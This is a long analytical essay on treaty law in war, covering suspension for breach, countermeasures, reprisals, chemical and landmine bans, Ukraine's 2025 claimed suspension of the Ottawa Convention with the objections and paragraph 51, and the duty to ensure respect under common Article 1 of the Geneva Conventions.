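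Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, uses prisoners of war to illustrate the rule's purpose in the Lieber Institute's *International Humanitarian Law and the Law of Treaties* (2025). If its enemy breaks the prisoner-of-war convention, a state may not respond by suspending the convention and mistreating the prisoners it holds. Those prisoners are the people the convention protects, and they usually had no say in their government's breach. The ICRC concludes that a state can end a Geneva Convention's application only by denouncing it, even after another party's material breach.

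The exception is narrow. It blocks suspension for breach but not a plea of changed circumstances, which Ukraine has made over landmines. It also covers individual provisions rather than whole treaties, so some articles of a treaty may qualify and others may not. The general law on war and treaties does not protect provisions outside the exception from suspension for material breach, because Article 18 of the International Law Commission's 2011 articles leaves that ground for suspension untouched.

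### Countermeasures

While a treaty duty is suspended, a state does not have to perform it. A countermeasure breaches a duty that is still in force, but the enemy's earlier wrong excuses the breach. The International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and tribunals often treat them as a statement of customary law.

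Under Article 49, Q may act only to make P stop its violation and repair the damage, not to punish P. Q must resume its duty once P complies, and should prefer reversible measures. Q also acts at its own risk, because if P's shells turn out to have contained only smoke, Q will have broken the law.

Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury. The United States stopped Air France's flights to Los Angeles because France would not let an American airline change aircraft in London. An arbitral tribunal accepted this in 1978, although the measure cost the French carriers rather more than France's refusal had cost the American airline. The International Court of Justice was stricter in 1997, when it found that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was a disproportionate response to Hungary's breach of a treaty on dams.

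Under Article 50, countermeasures may not affect certain duties. These include the duty to refrain from the threat or use of force, the duty to protect fundamental human rights, "obligations of a humanitarian character prohibiting reprisals", and duties under peremptory norms, which are rules that states cannot set aside even by treaty. Eritrea relied on the article when Ethiopia suspended exchanges of prisoners of war. The commission that heard the claim in 2003 thought Eritrea's argument was well founded in law but did not prove that Ethiopia had violated its duty to send prisoners home.

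A state can never defend firing sarin as a countermeasure, because firing it is a use of force. Building a plant to make sarin involves no force, and the rule that excludes countermeasures affecting certain humanitarian obligations may not prevent a state from defending the construction as a countermeasure. The International Law Commission modelled that exclusion on Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but the exclusion's wording covers only obligations that prohibit reprisals, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on production does not mention reprisals.

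The rule on third states is a bigger obstacle for Q. P's wrong excuses Q's conduct only towards P. A countermeasure may harm other states' *interests*, as when a suspended trade agreement bankrupts a company in a third country, but it does not excuse violating their *rights*. Every party to the Convention has a right to have Q refrain from making sarin, and P's attack did not cancel that right. Inspectors have similar protection. According to the commentary in *Countermeasures*, a host state cannot retaliate against an international organisation's officials, because it owes its duties towards them to the organisation, not to the wrongdoer.

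A treaty between two rivals has no other parties whose rights would limit countermeasures. In 2023, after Russia stopped carrying out parts of New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, the United States withheld data and notifications and refused to host Russian inspectors. It called these steps countermeasures. Verification broke down first, while both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads. Such measures are only partly reversible because, as the Commission's commentary points out, notice of an activity is worthless once the activity has taken place.

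### Reprisals in war

Reprisals involve force, and the law of war regulates them separately. Armies long treated them as a legitimate way to enforce the rules. Some people still defend a reprisal if it follows a serious violation, comes after a warning and as a last resort, is proportionate, and ends when the enemy complies.

Treaties have since banned reprisals against many targets. The Geneva Conventions forbid them against the wounded, the sick and the shipwrecked, medical staff, prisoners of war, and civilians in enemy hands. Additional Protocol I of 1977 extends the ban to attacks on civilians generally and on civilian property, cultural sites, food and water supplies, the natural environment, dams and nuclear power stations.

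Enemy soldiers who are still fighting appear on neither list, so the rules on reprisals do not protect them. If no weapons ban existed, Q could argue that a sarin attack on P's trenches was a lawful reprisal, and the retaliation reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol kept that possibility open. Today the promise never to *use* chemical weapons protects those soldiers.

States still disagree about reprisals against civilians in enemy territory. In 2000 a trial chamber of the ICTY, in a case about killings in Bosnia's Lašva Valley, held that general international law forbids them, whether or not a state has joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The chamber thought it absurd to ban such reprisals in civil wars but allow them between states. It relied heavily on the growth of human rights law, and governments' conduct gives its ruling less support. The United States has never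 ratified the protocol, and Britain ratified it in 1998 but reserved a right to answer serious and deliberate attacks on civilians with measures the protocol forbids, after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government.

The law on reprisals is also uncertain in civil wars, because neither common Article 3 nor the 1977 protocol on such wars mentions reprisals. The trial chamber quoted the Commission's view that Article 3 rules out any reprisal incompatible with humane treatment. That reading protects captives and civilians better than it protects rebels who are still fighting.

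### Humanitarian treaties, disarmament treaties or both

Q's right to suspend the Chemical Weapons Convention thus depends largely on whether Article 60(5) covers weapons bans. The negotiators in Vienna had the Geneva Conventions in mind, which a weapons ban only partly resembles. Like humanitarian treaties, a ban protects people from an especially cruel or indiscriminate weapon, but it is also a disarmament bargain in which states must give up arms on the understanding that others will do the same.

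Kolb, in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), classifies the landmine treaty as primarily a disarmament treaty, and as partly humanitarian because it bans the use of mines. He thinks Article 60(5) would "probably" have stopped Ukraine from suspending the treaty for breach even if Russia had been a party. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025), reject the division between disarmament and humanitarian elements. They call the treaty "humanitarian disarmament" and treat its bans on production and stockpiling, minefield clearance and help for victims as parts of one effort to reduce suffering.

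Because Article 60(5) refers to provisions, the natural way to apply it is to take a ban apart.

| Part of the ban | How it protects people | Cover under Article 60(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Directly, by sparing them the weapon | Very probable |
| Clearing mines and helping victims | Directly, often after the war | Probable |
| Production and stockpiling | Indirectly, by leaving armies nothing to use | Disputed |
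| Declarations and inspections | Indirectly, by exposing hidden stocks | Doubtful |

On this reading, Q could not suspend the ban on using sarin but might suspend the bans on making and storing it. Q could then own sarin but not use it, much as under the 1925 Protocol, though without that treaty's right to retaliate.

Lawyers who think a ban is indivisible object that excluding possession from Article 60(5) defeats the ban's purpose. An army with stocks of sarin, trained crews and a grievance is much more likely to use sarin than an army with none. The argument is even stronger for the Biological Weapons Convention, because its ban on use rests on its ban on possession. Article 60(5) would protect almost nothing in that treaty if it did not cover possession. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention also accepted the ban as a package, and few would have destroyed their stocks if others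 could resume production after the first violation.

That last argument resembles the general test for setting aside some clauses of a treaty and keeping the rest. But that test does not govern suspension for breach, because Article 60 expressly allows suspension "in whole or in part".

The textual argument for division is that the drafters of Article 60(5) exempted certain provisions rather than whole humanitarian treaties. A broader reading would also be hard to limit. Almost any arms control treaty can be said to save lives, and preambles regularly include that claim, so the exception could override much of the rule on radical change that disarmament treaties made necessary. Division can also be defended on security grounds. If P is building up its sarin stocks, Q's government will want some way to respond before the next attack.

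The indivisible reading is persuasive for the biological treaty and fairly persuasive for the rules on production and stockpiling in the other two treaties. It is weak for inspections, because an inspection protects people only if it leads someone to stop a violation, and states value inspections largely because they reassure them about each other.

### What absolute wording adds

Parties may replace the general rules on breach with their own, which lawyers call *special law*. Article 60(4) of the Vienna Convention preserves any treaty provision that applies in the event of a breach, and Article 55 of the 2001 articles does much the same for countermeasures. A weapons ban can therefore draw protection from its own terms as well as from Article 60(5).

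The commentary in *Countermeasures* nearly settles whether these clauses rule out countermeasures. It explains that a provision against suspending performance of an obligation "under any circumstances" excludes countermeasures affecting that obligation. It adds that a ban on reservations may have the same effect, if it shows that the parties meant to allow no departures from the obligation. The chemical and landmine treaties have such a ban, but the biological treaty does not.

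However, a promise never to produce sarin under any circumstances differs slightly from a promise never to suspend the treaty. Q could argue that the phrase "under any circumstances" describes the duty only while the treaty operates, and that suspension stops the whole article from operating, including that phrase. The International Court of Justice gave this argument some support in its 1971 opinion on Namibia, which said that the general right to end a treaty for breach exists even if the treaty does not mention it. Q could add that the same phrase does not prevent withdrawal.

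The other parties have the stronger argument, because an enemy's violation is a circumstance, and the one that negotiators who remembered the 1925 reservations were most likely to have in mind. If P's use of sarin allowed Q to make it, Q would be free to make sarin in some circumstances, which the treaty rules out. Withdrawal is different because the treaty expressly allows it. Still, this argument depends on how the treaty is interpreted, and it doesn't extend to declarations and inspections, which the "under any circumstances" wording does not cover.

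Negotiators who cannot rely on Article 60(5), who may include those drafting limits on AI training, should write a non-suspension clause under which no party may suspend any part of the treaty because another party has broken it. The clause should also rule out countermeasures by name, since a state can take them without claiming to suspend anything, and it should cover reporting and inspection.

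Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention offers the injured state one alternative. The treaty's members can restrict a violator's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures against it, and bring grave cases to the UN Security Council. Without a remedy like this, a government that sees its enemy break the limits has a strong reason to give notice of withdrawal.

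## Ukraine's attempt to suspend the landmine treaty

The Ottawa Convention does not mention suspension, but in July 2025 Ukraine became the first party to claim that it could suspend the treaty. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine, had never joined the treaty and was laying mines on a vast scale. Ukraine's is probably the most sympathetic case anyone could make against keeping the treaty binding in war.

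### From decree to notice

Ukraine had fallen behind on its duties under the treaty long before 2025. It reported 6.4 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines in 2006, missed its 2010 deadline for destroying them, and still had almost 3.4 million in 2020. Most of the reduction came after 2015, when Ukraine was already fighting Russian-backed forces. Zavorotko and Plotnikov, the two defence ministry lawyers writing for the Lieber Institute, claim that no other party has reduced its stocks during a war. Colombia had done so by 2004, but the figures still show that Ukraine did not turn against the treaty as soon as it was at war.

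In 2016 and 2018 Ukraine wrote to the UN asking for a solution for parties attacked by a non-party. According to the two lawyers, it got no response. After the full-scale invasion of 2022, Ukraine announced that it would destroy its remaining mines once the fighting had ended and it had recovered its territory.

President Volodymyr Zelensky's decree of 29 June 2025 referred to withdrawal, which under the treaty could not have taken effect until the war ended. The government's bill of 11 July provided for suspension instead. Parliament passed it on 15 July, with 299 of the 334 members present voting for it and none voting against or abstaining. Zelensky signed the law the same day, and it entered into force on 17 July. On 18 July Ukraine notified the UN Secretary-General that it had suspended the treaty from the previous day.

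The notice cites the Vienna Convention without naming an article or giving a reason. The government gave its reasons in a note to the bill, which said that Ukraine shared the treaty's principles and meant to comply again once the military threat had passed, so withdrawal was not advisable. Suspension would allow "unlimited use of necessary types of weapons" in the meantime. According to Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, the bill also contains a long list of criteria for deciding when the war is over.

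### Ukraine's reasons

The foreign ministry defended the decree in a statement carried in Ukrinform's *MFA explains Ukraine's decision to withdraw from Ottawa Convention*. It argued that Russia, which is not a party to the treaty, had used mines extensively since 2014 and on a mass scale since 2022, and that this gave it an "asymmetric advantage". The ministry said these circumstances did not exist when Ukraine joined the treaty and nobody could have foreseen them. It added that the treaty restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself under the UN Charter, and that giving up the ban was necessary and proportionate because the country's survival was at stake.

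The note to the bill lists two more changes in circumstances. Russia, Britain and the United States promised in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum not to use force against Ukraine, and Russia broke that promise. Ukraine also accuses Russia's leaders of wanting to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation. The legal basis for citing these changes is Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances.

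The Ukrainian public strongly supported the decision. Ukrainians had watched their army's offensive stall in Russian minefields, and Zavorotko and Plotnikov write that campaigners' claim that mines would do nothing to help against Russia "simply rings hollow" in Ukraine. They also argue that Russia will mine any land Ukraine loses, without records or maps, so a ban that helps Russia advance may not protect civilians.

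That is a serious military argument, but it is not a legal ground for suspension. Self-defence is not a legal ground either, because under the International Law Commission's 2011 articles it does not override provisions that states wrote to apply in armed conflict, and a ban on using mines is plainly such a provision. Ukraine could make a better case for suspending the bans on producing and storing mines, which are also peacetime activities, but the treaty's "never under any circumstances" covers those bans too.

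### Objections based on the text

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argue that "under any circumstances" obviously includes armed conflict, and that the drafters took the phrase from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where its meaning was already established. They also cite the treaty's ban on reservations and its preamble, which relies on the principle that parties to a conflict are limited in their choice of weapons.

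The ICBL goes further and suggests that a suspension could amount to a reservation, which the treaty forbids. This is the weakest of the textual objections, because a state makes a reservation when it joins a treaty, and Ukraine acted nineteen years after becoming a party. The ban on reservations is more useful as evidence that the drafters did not want states to choose their own exceptions.

The rule on postponed withdrawal creates the greatest difficulty for Ukraine. If a party at war cannot leave the treaty, it would be strange if it could stop complying at once by calling its exit temporary. Ukraine can reply that the rule mentions only withdrawal, and that Article 62 treats withdrawal and suspension as separate options. In his Lieber Institute essay of April 2026, Robert Kolb accepts that a right to withdraw may include a right to suspend, on the principle that whoever can do more can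 do less. But he argues that suspension must then meet the same conditions as withdrawal. On that reading, Ukraine's suspension would take effect only when the war ended, when Ukraine intends to be complying again.

Kolb also finds that the Vienna Convention's other grounds do not help Ukraine, leaving only Article 62 to consider. The other parties have not consented to a suspension. Ukraine can physically refrain from laying mines, even if doing so puts it at a disadvantage. The treaty does not depend on diplomatic relations, so breaking them off would not help.

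### Proposals that negotiators rejected in 1997

*An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) confirms most of what the ICBL says about the wartime exception that negotiators rejected. Maslen and Herby were members of the Red Cross delegation to the final negotiating conference, in Oslo in September 1997.

According to Maslen and Herby, one state asked in June 1997 for an exception to the ban on using mines "in exceptional circumstances". In Oslo the same state proposed a "temporary arrangement" that would have let a country use mines in such circumstances for its national security, provided it followed the law of war. The other participants "roundly rejected" the idea because they thought any such exception would undermine the whole treaty.

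The state that Maslen and Herby leave unnamed was probably Venezuela. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, reports that Venezuela wanted to keep a right to use mines when its security and territorial integrity were "seriously menaced". Unlike the ICBL's version, the wording that Maslen and Herby quote is not limited to conflicts with a non-party state or an armed group.

Negotiators turned down several related ideas:

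- Some states wanted to allow reservations during armed conflict, or to delete the bar on reservations altogether.
- The United States wanted an exception for Korea, where mines formed part of the defences against the North.
- The United States also sought a right to withdraw if attacked. Peace Magazine describes the American request as withdrawal on 90 days' notice or in times of conflict.

Maslen and Herby also explain why the treaty does not mention war in its main promise. Austria's first draft had a separate article applying the treaty "in all circumstances, including armed conflict and times of peace". After experts discussed it in Vienna in February 1997, Austria dropped the article as superfluous, because the parties already promised "never under any circumstances" to use mines. This is good evidence that the drafters understood the phrase to cover war.

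The record of what the Oslo conference "rejected" is incomplete because, as Velin notes, the conference took no votes, although its rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. Instead, the chairman judged where most delegations stood. The African states made up about a third of the participants, enough to block concessions to the United States.

Rejecting an exception also does not necessarily exclude suspension. The 1997 proposal would have let a government judge for itself when circumstances were exceptional, whereas Article 62 sets a far stricter test that applies to treaties generally. A lawyer for Ukraine could argue that the negotiators refused to add a loose exception to the treaty but kept the narrow one that already existed in general treaty law. The American request is harder to reconcile with that argument, because the United States asked for release from the treaty when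 attacked and the conference instead adopted a rule that keeps an attacked state bound by it.

### Article 73 and the plea of changed circumstances

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argue that Ukraine cannot use Article 62 at all, because Article 73 excludes it once hostilities break out between states. They cite a commentary edited by Oliver Dörr and Kirsten Schmalenbach, which lists the outbreak of hostilities as an exception to Article 62 that "is not covered by the Convention".

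That passage shows only that Article 73 leaves open what hostilities do to a treaty, so the article neither releases Ukraine from the treaty nor defeats its argument. The answer has to come from customary law. According to the commentary, states have historically treated hostilities as a changed circumstance, and Article 18 of the International Law Commission's 2011 articles, which deal specifically with war, still allows states to invoke changed circumstances.

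The broader reading would also create a problem for Ukraine's critics. If the war takes this dispute outside the Vienna Convention, they cannot rely on Article 42, which limits the grounds for suspension, or Article 65, which requires notice and time for objections. Switzerland relied partly on the Convention when it objected to Ukraine's suspension. Kolb avoids this problem by noting that customary law also obliges a state to consult the other parties, though with less strict procedures.

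Because of Article 73, Ukraine may need to restate its case under customary law, since its notice relied only on the Vienna Convention. The customary test for changed circumstances is much the same.

### Ukraine's case under Article 62

Kolb points out that no international tribunal has found a fundamental change of circumstances since the Vienna Convention entered into force. Ukraine would have to be the first to succeed with this argument and meet every condition in Article 62 of the convention.

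One condition is that the parties did not foresee the change. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic object that Ukraine could have foreseen being in *some* war one day. Kolb replies, in effect, that the test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, and that this must be proved. That helps Ukraine, since it would be hard to prove that anyone in 1997 foresaw the invasion of 2022.

But the answer depends on how Ukraine describes the change. If the change is war, the parties foresaw it, because they wrote a rule about leaving the treaty during one. They also seem to have foreseen war against a hostile neighbour outside the treaty, judging by the long argument over Korea. And they knew that Russia would probably stay out. Velin reports that delegates in Oslo were saying Russia would not sign an unambiguous ban in the foreseeable future, and Russia was still outside the treaty when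 Ukraine joined years later. Ukraine's case is strongest if it describes the change very specifically, as an invasion by a state that had promised not to use force against it and that wants to destroy it as a nation.

A specific description of the old circumstances makes it harder to meet the next condition, that they were an essential basis of the consent of *the parties*, not just of Ukraine. Only four governments took part in the Budapest Memorandum, and of those only Ukraine and Britain belong to the Ottawa Convention. It is hard to see why Peru or Mozambique would have joined a landmine treaty because of security assurances to Ukraine. Kolb suggests that Ukraine may have consented on the implied condition that it would never be at a disadvantage against a non-party willing to use mines. But any party with such a neighbour could claim the same condition, which would leave the phrase "never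 under any circumstances" with very little effect.

The change must also radically transform the duties Ukraine still has to perform. The duty not to lay mines has become far more burdensome, but it requires the same restraint as before. The duty to clear mines has changed much more, since mines and other explosive hazards now contaminate about 23 percent of Ukraine's territory. The treaty already addresses this by allowing extensions of the time for clearance.

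Ukraine's delay may also count against it, because a state can lose a plea of changed circumstances by waiting, just as it can lose a plea of breach. Ukraine's own foreign ministry dates Russia's extensive use of mines to 2014. Ukraine can answer that it raised the problem in 2016 and 2018, and that the full-scale invasion was a far greater change.

Kolb takes a position between the two sides. He thinks the war could arguably count as a fundamental change of circumstances, though perhaps not for the ban on use, which is closely tied to armed conflict and worded in absolute terms. Ukraine's argument might then apply only to production and stockpiling, which would be little help to an army that wants to lay mines. In any case, he writes, the suspension could not take effect immediately or by Ukraine's decision alone. Ukraine remains bound unless its argument from changed circumstances succeeds,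 which he considers "quite uncertain".

His strongest argument is procedural. Article 65 requires a state to give reasons and normally to wait three months, but Ukraine gave no reasons and dated its suspension to the day before it sent the notice. Ukraine could claim special urgency, which the article allows for, but it would still have to seek a settlement with any state that objected. Even a state with a winning argument under Article 62 could not have suspended the treaty this way.

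### The objections and paragraph 51

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic urged the other parties to object by 17 October 2025, three months after Ukraine's claimed suspension date. Three states objected that day. The final report of the December meeting of parties to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention lists the following responses.

| State | Date in 2025 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Switzerland | 17 October | Objection to the UN Secretary-General |
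| Norway | 20 October | Objection to the UN Secretary-General |
| France | 20 October | Communication to the UN Secretariat |
| Australia and the United Kingdom | 23 October | Statement |
| Ireland | 11 November | Letter to the UN about an objection it had sent directly to Ukraine |
| New Zealand | 25 November | Communication to the UN Secretary-General |
| Colombia | 4 December | Objection to the UN Secretary-General |

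Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* also counts New Zealand among the formal objectors, though the final report lists New Zealand's letter separately. Either way, only a handful of the treaty's more than 160 parties objected individually, and several of these were friends of Ukraine. Switzerland condemned Russia's invasion and its mine-laying "in the strongest possible terms", then told Ukraine that its announcement had no legal effect. Colombia's objection carries particular weight because Colombia kept to the ban throughout its war with mine-laying guerrillas.

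The parties met in Geneva from 1 to 5 December. The ICBL asked them to state that suspension was "not permitted". It warned that saying only that the treaty did "not provide for" suspension would not settle the question, because a government could argue that the general law of treaties provided for it. After what Norwegian People's Aid called "challenging negotiations", the campaigners got most of what they wanted. In paragraph 51 of the final report, the meeting declared that the treaty "does not allow" suspension, so a party cannot suspend its obligations under it. The meeting also called on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to engage further within the treaty, and invited it to a cooperative dialogue.

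Paragraph 51 applies to every party, in peace as well as war, so other governments will cite it first if another state tries to suspend the treaty. Its legal weight is harder to judge. Two months earlier, Zavorotko and Plotnikov had written that a meeting of the parties has no power to rule on violations, and that its opinion would have little authority for Ukraine after the parties had failed for a decade to deal with Russia's aggression. An agreement among the parties does affect how lawyers interpret a treaty, but the final report does not list Ukraine as a participant, so Ukraine could argue that it never agreed.

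The wording also leaves room for Kolb's residual argument. Paragraph 51 covers what the Ottawa Convention allows, while Article 62 belongs to the general law of treaties, so Ukraine could accept the paragraph and still claim that the general law lets it suspend the convention. To rule out this claim, the parties would have had to declare that war can never count as a fundamental change of circumstances under the convention.

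The meeting also did not order a fact-finding mission to Ukraine, although the treaty provides for one. The same final report welcomed Ukraine's updated plan for clearing mines, so the parties were still working with Ukraine on one part of the treaty while disputing its claim to have suspended all of it. The parties meet around the start of December each year. As of early December 2026, paragraph 51 was their latest known decision on the suspension.

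### Ukraine's mines since the notice

Evidence that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines predates the suspension. Ukraine was already investigating reports that its forces had fired rocket-delivered mines in and around Russian-occupied Izium in 2022. For 2024 and 2025, Landmine Monitor found "increasing indications" of Ukrainian use but could not establish its scale.

The 2026 edition is much more definite, finding that Ukraine has been using and producing mines in violation of the treaty, including "3D-printed and drone-dropped mines", according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Human Rights Watch, which contributed to the research, adds that Ukraine has acquired newly assembled mines and still holds old stocks it should have destroyed. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026) also reports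 the finding, along with the Monitor's judgement that contamination in Ukraine reflects the most extensive use of mines anywhere in decades. The Monitor emphasises Russia's extensive use since the invasion.

TASS's *Kiev produces, uses prohibited mines in breach of its commitments* (2026) quotes more detail from the Monitor. TASS, a Russian state agency, has an obvious interest in the story, so its selection needs some caution. The article reports that a Ukrainian organisation called DrukArmy, or "3D Print Army", has mass-produced a mine called "Wing" since at least June 2025 and claims to receive orders directly from the military. If that is correct, production began before Ukraine sent its notice, and probably before parliament saw the bill, so the suspension gave legal cover to production that was already under way.

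Because the suspension has no effect, or at least none yet, each of these mines puts Ukraine in breach of the treaty. A valid suspension would have made them lawful under it. Ukraine's ally Poland has left the treaty and could now export mines without violating it, but Ukraine would still violate it by accepting them. Ukraine also keeps its duties to destroy its stocks and clear its land, and it will not need to ratify the treaty again when the war ends.

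None of this stopped Ukraine from making and laying mines. The rule on postponed withdrawal kept Ukraine in the treaty, but no court can hear the case unless Ukraine agrees. The governments best placed to pressure Ukraine are mostly helping it fight, and diplomatic objections do little to deter a government that believes its country may not survive.

Kolb worries that governments will see Ukraine being held to the treaty and decline to join treaties that they cannot leave during a war. Lebanon is a counterexample because it joined during a war, though it had less to give up. Ukraine's experience gives a state that expects a mine-laying neighbour to invade a reason to stay out of the treaty, or to leave before a war prevents it from doing so.

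## Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions and the duty to ensure respect

Ten governments responded individually when Ukraine claimed to suspend the Ottawa Convention, though that treaty's main promise did not oblige the other parties to act. The Geneva Conventions may require more. In Article 1, common to all four, states "undertake to respect and to ensure respect for the present Convention in all circumstances". Lawyers broadly agree that this keeps a state bound whatever its enemy does. They disagree about whether "ensure respect" also obliges a state to act when other countries break the Conventions in a war it is not fighting.

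### The two promises

A state "respects" the Conventions when everyone who acts for it, from soldiers and prison guards to ministers, follows their rules. The promise to "ensure respect" also covers at least the rest of the state's own people. According to EJIL: Talk!'s summary of the ICRC's 2025 commentary on the Fourth Convention, which protects civilians, this internal duty covers the state apparatus, the armed forces and the population. A government can therefore breach Article 1 by regularly tolerating private attacks on people the Convention protects. In August 2025 a UN commission of inquiry reported many attacks on Palestinians in the West Bank that settler-soldiers had carried out or that Israeli forces had watched without acting.

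The words "in all circumstances" apply to both promises, to respect the Conventions and to ensure respect for them. Massingham and McConnachie (2020), in *Ensuring respect for international humanitarian law*, take the words to require good faith in peace as well as war, including putting the Conventions into national law. A treaty binds its parties even without a promise to respect it. The Red Cross commentary on the Third Convention, *Article 1* (2021), attributes the added promise to the Conventions' special character, since many of their rules express "elementary considerations of humanity".

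The phrase "in all circumstances" does not remove exceptions that the Conventions contain. The Fourth Convention, for example, lets an occupying army destroy property if military operations make this "absolutely necessary". A commander who demolishes a house for that reason still respects the Convention.

### From the 1906 convention to 1949

The Geneva Convention of 1906, on wounded soldiers, ceased to bind anyone in a war if a single belligerent had not joined it. Lawyers call such a provision a *si omnes* clause, from the Latin for "if all". Suppose eight parties to the convention were at war, and a small country outside it entered the war with one battalion. The eight would then have owed each other nothing under the convention, although none of them had broken it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol avoided this problem because it kept its parties bound "as between themselves".

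Two conventions of 1929, on the wounded and on prisoners of war, dropped the rule. Each required its parties to respect it "in all circumstances" and added that, if one belligerent had not joined, the others remained bound towards each other. The 1949 drafters put these two provisions in separate articles. Article 1 kept "in all circumstances" and added the promise to "ensure respect". Article 2 kept the parties bound towards each other, and also bound them towards an enemy outside the treaty if that enemy "accepts and applies" its rules. That condition preserved a little reciprocity, but it has no practical effect now that every state is a party.

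Lawyers today understand "in all circumstances" to mean, among other things, that a government may not excuse its own violations by saying that the enemy broke the Conventions first. The ILA Reporter, an Australian international law blog, finds support for this in other articles, which limit withdrawal from the Conventions during a war, stop states from reducing the protections by special agreement, and stop protected people from renouncing their rights. The bans on reprisals against prisoners and civilians in enemy hands also support this reading.

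A government also may not excuse violations by saying that the enemy started the war. The preamble to Additional Protocol I of 1977 rejects any distinction based on the origin of the conflict or the causes the parties fight for. Soldiers who surrender are entitled to the same treatment whether they were invading or defending. A state that is attacked has wider freedom to suspend treaties, but it may not suspend these protections. Nearly every government at war claims to be defending itself, so if only the victim's soldiers were protected, each side would deny protection to the other's and soon nobody would have it.

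Reciprocity can still be a reason to comply. According to another contribution to the ILA Reporter, states that follow the Conventions have an interest in encouraging reciprocity because they want the same protection for their own people.

### The Red Cross case for an external duty

The ICRC thinks Article 1 also has an external side. Henckaerts (2025), who leads the ICRC's commentary project, introduced its newest commentary in *Protecting civilians in good faith* in October 2025, after five years of research and consultation. According to EJIL: Talk!, the commentary divides the external duty into a negative duty not to contribute to violations by others and a positive duty to do everything reasonably in a state's power to prevent or end them. The external duty applies to civil wars as well as wars between states.

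The positive part is a duty to try, not to succeed. Lawyers call the standard *due diligence*, and what it requires depends on a state's knowledge of the violations, its influence and its means. Suppose country N's army is shelling hospitals. M supplies the shells, while L is a distant state with a small embassy in N's capital. On the Red Cross reading, M must look into the reports and assess the risk before sending more shells, refuse to send them if they would facilitate further violations, and use its position as a supplier to press N to stop. L has much less influence and might do enough by protesting and supporting an investigation. Neither M nor L breaches Article 1 merely because N ignores them.

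The commentary lists measures such as diplomatic pressure, public condemnation, arms embargoes, economic restrictions and recourse to international courts. None involves fighting, and Article 1 does not give a state the right to invade another to enforce the Conventions.

UN investigators have begun to apply this reading. The UN's fact-finding mission for Sudan invoked Article 1 when it recommended that states halt all material support to the warring parties, including support through private companies and transit routes. It also recommended extending the UN arms embargo on Darfur to the whole country. A member of the mission wrote the EJIL: Talk! essay, so its account is sympathetic. The recommendations also come from independent experts and do not show that governments accept the duty.

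### The case for a narrower reading

Article 1 does not say *whose* respect a state must ensure. The records of the 1949 conference give some support to critics who say the duty does not extend to other countries' conduct. Delegates from Norway and the United States understood the new words to concern a state's own population, which mattered because the Conventions were about to cover civil wars. The ICRC's representative explained them more broadly, saying the parties should do all they could to have the Conventions' principles applied universally. But he did not speak for a state, and the conference never seriously debated a duty to supervise other countries' wars. Governments do not usually accept so large a duty without discussing it.

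Both sides also cite Jean Pictet, who edited the first Red Cross commentaries in the 1950s. According to the ILA Reporter, his 1952 volume says that other states, whether neutral, allied or enemy, "must endeavor" to bring a violator back to respect for the Conventions. A critique published by the Lieber Institute responds that his 1960 volume uses "should" each time it mentions an external duty. The critique also says that the commentary was its editors' private work, covered Article 1 in about one printed page, and stated much more clearly that the Conventions do not depend on reciprocity. If Pictet had meant to describe a far-reaching legal duty, he would probably have given it more space.

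Some critics also object to how the broader reading spread. They say experts and private bodies are amending the Conventions by reinterpreting them, without the diplomatic conference that an amendment would need. This objection is weaker if governments and courts have since adopted the reading themselves, because later practice counts for more than drafting records when lawyers interpret a treaty.

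The United States is the most important government that takes the narrower view of Article 1. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, discussed the article in an April 2016 speech about the war against ISIL, published as *International Law, Legal Diplomacy, and the Counter-ISIL Campaign* (Egan, 2016). He described how the United States encourages its partners to follow the law of war, and noted that some people thought Article 1 legally required these steps "and more" towards every state and armed group in a conflict. Just Security quotes his reply: "[W]e do not share this expansive interpretation". He said the United States would promote compliance as a matter of policy.

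Just Security calls this a "very carefully modulated statement". Egan rejected a positive duty towards everyone fighting anywhere, which leaves room to accept that a state must not encourage or help its own partners to commit violations. That negative duty depends less on Article 1, because the general law of state responsibility already forbids a state to aid another's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances. Most of the practical dispute therefore concerns the positive duty, and how much a supplier must find out before it sends weapons.

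The ILA Reporter contributor who mentioned reciprocity is less sceptical than Egan. This contributor agrees that states should do everything in their power to ensure respect, but rejects one claimed element of the duty because no state practice supports it.

### What the International Court of Justice has said

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) first relied on Article 1 in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. The CIA had given the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, a manual on guerrilla warfare that discussed "neutralising" local judges and officials. The Court found that the United States had a duty not to encourage the contras to violate common Article 3 and had broken that duty by giving them the manual, though it did not hold the United States responsible for everything the contras did. The duty came from the general principles of humanitarian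 law as well as from the Conventions, so leaving the Conventions would not have ended it.

*Declaration of Judge Cleveland* interprets the 1986 judgment as covering at least cases where violations were "likely or foreseeable", or where the state knew of allegations against the fighters it supported. This supports the negative duty well, but it is weaker evidence for the positive one, because the United States had armed the contras and given them the manual, rather than merely failing to act against violations by forces it had no ties to.

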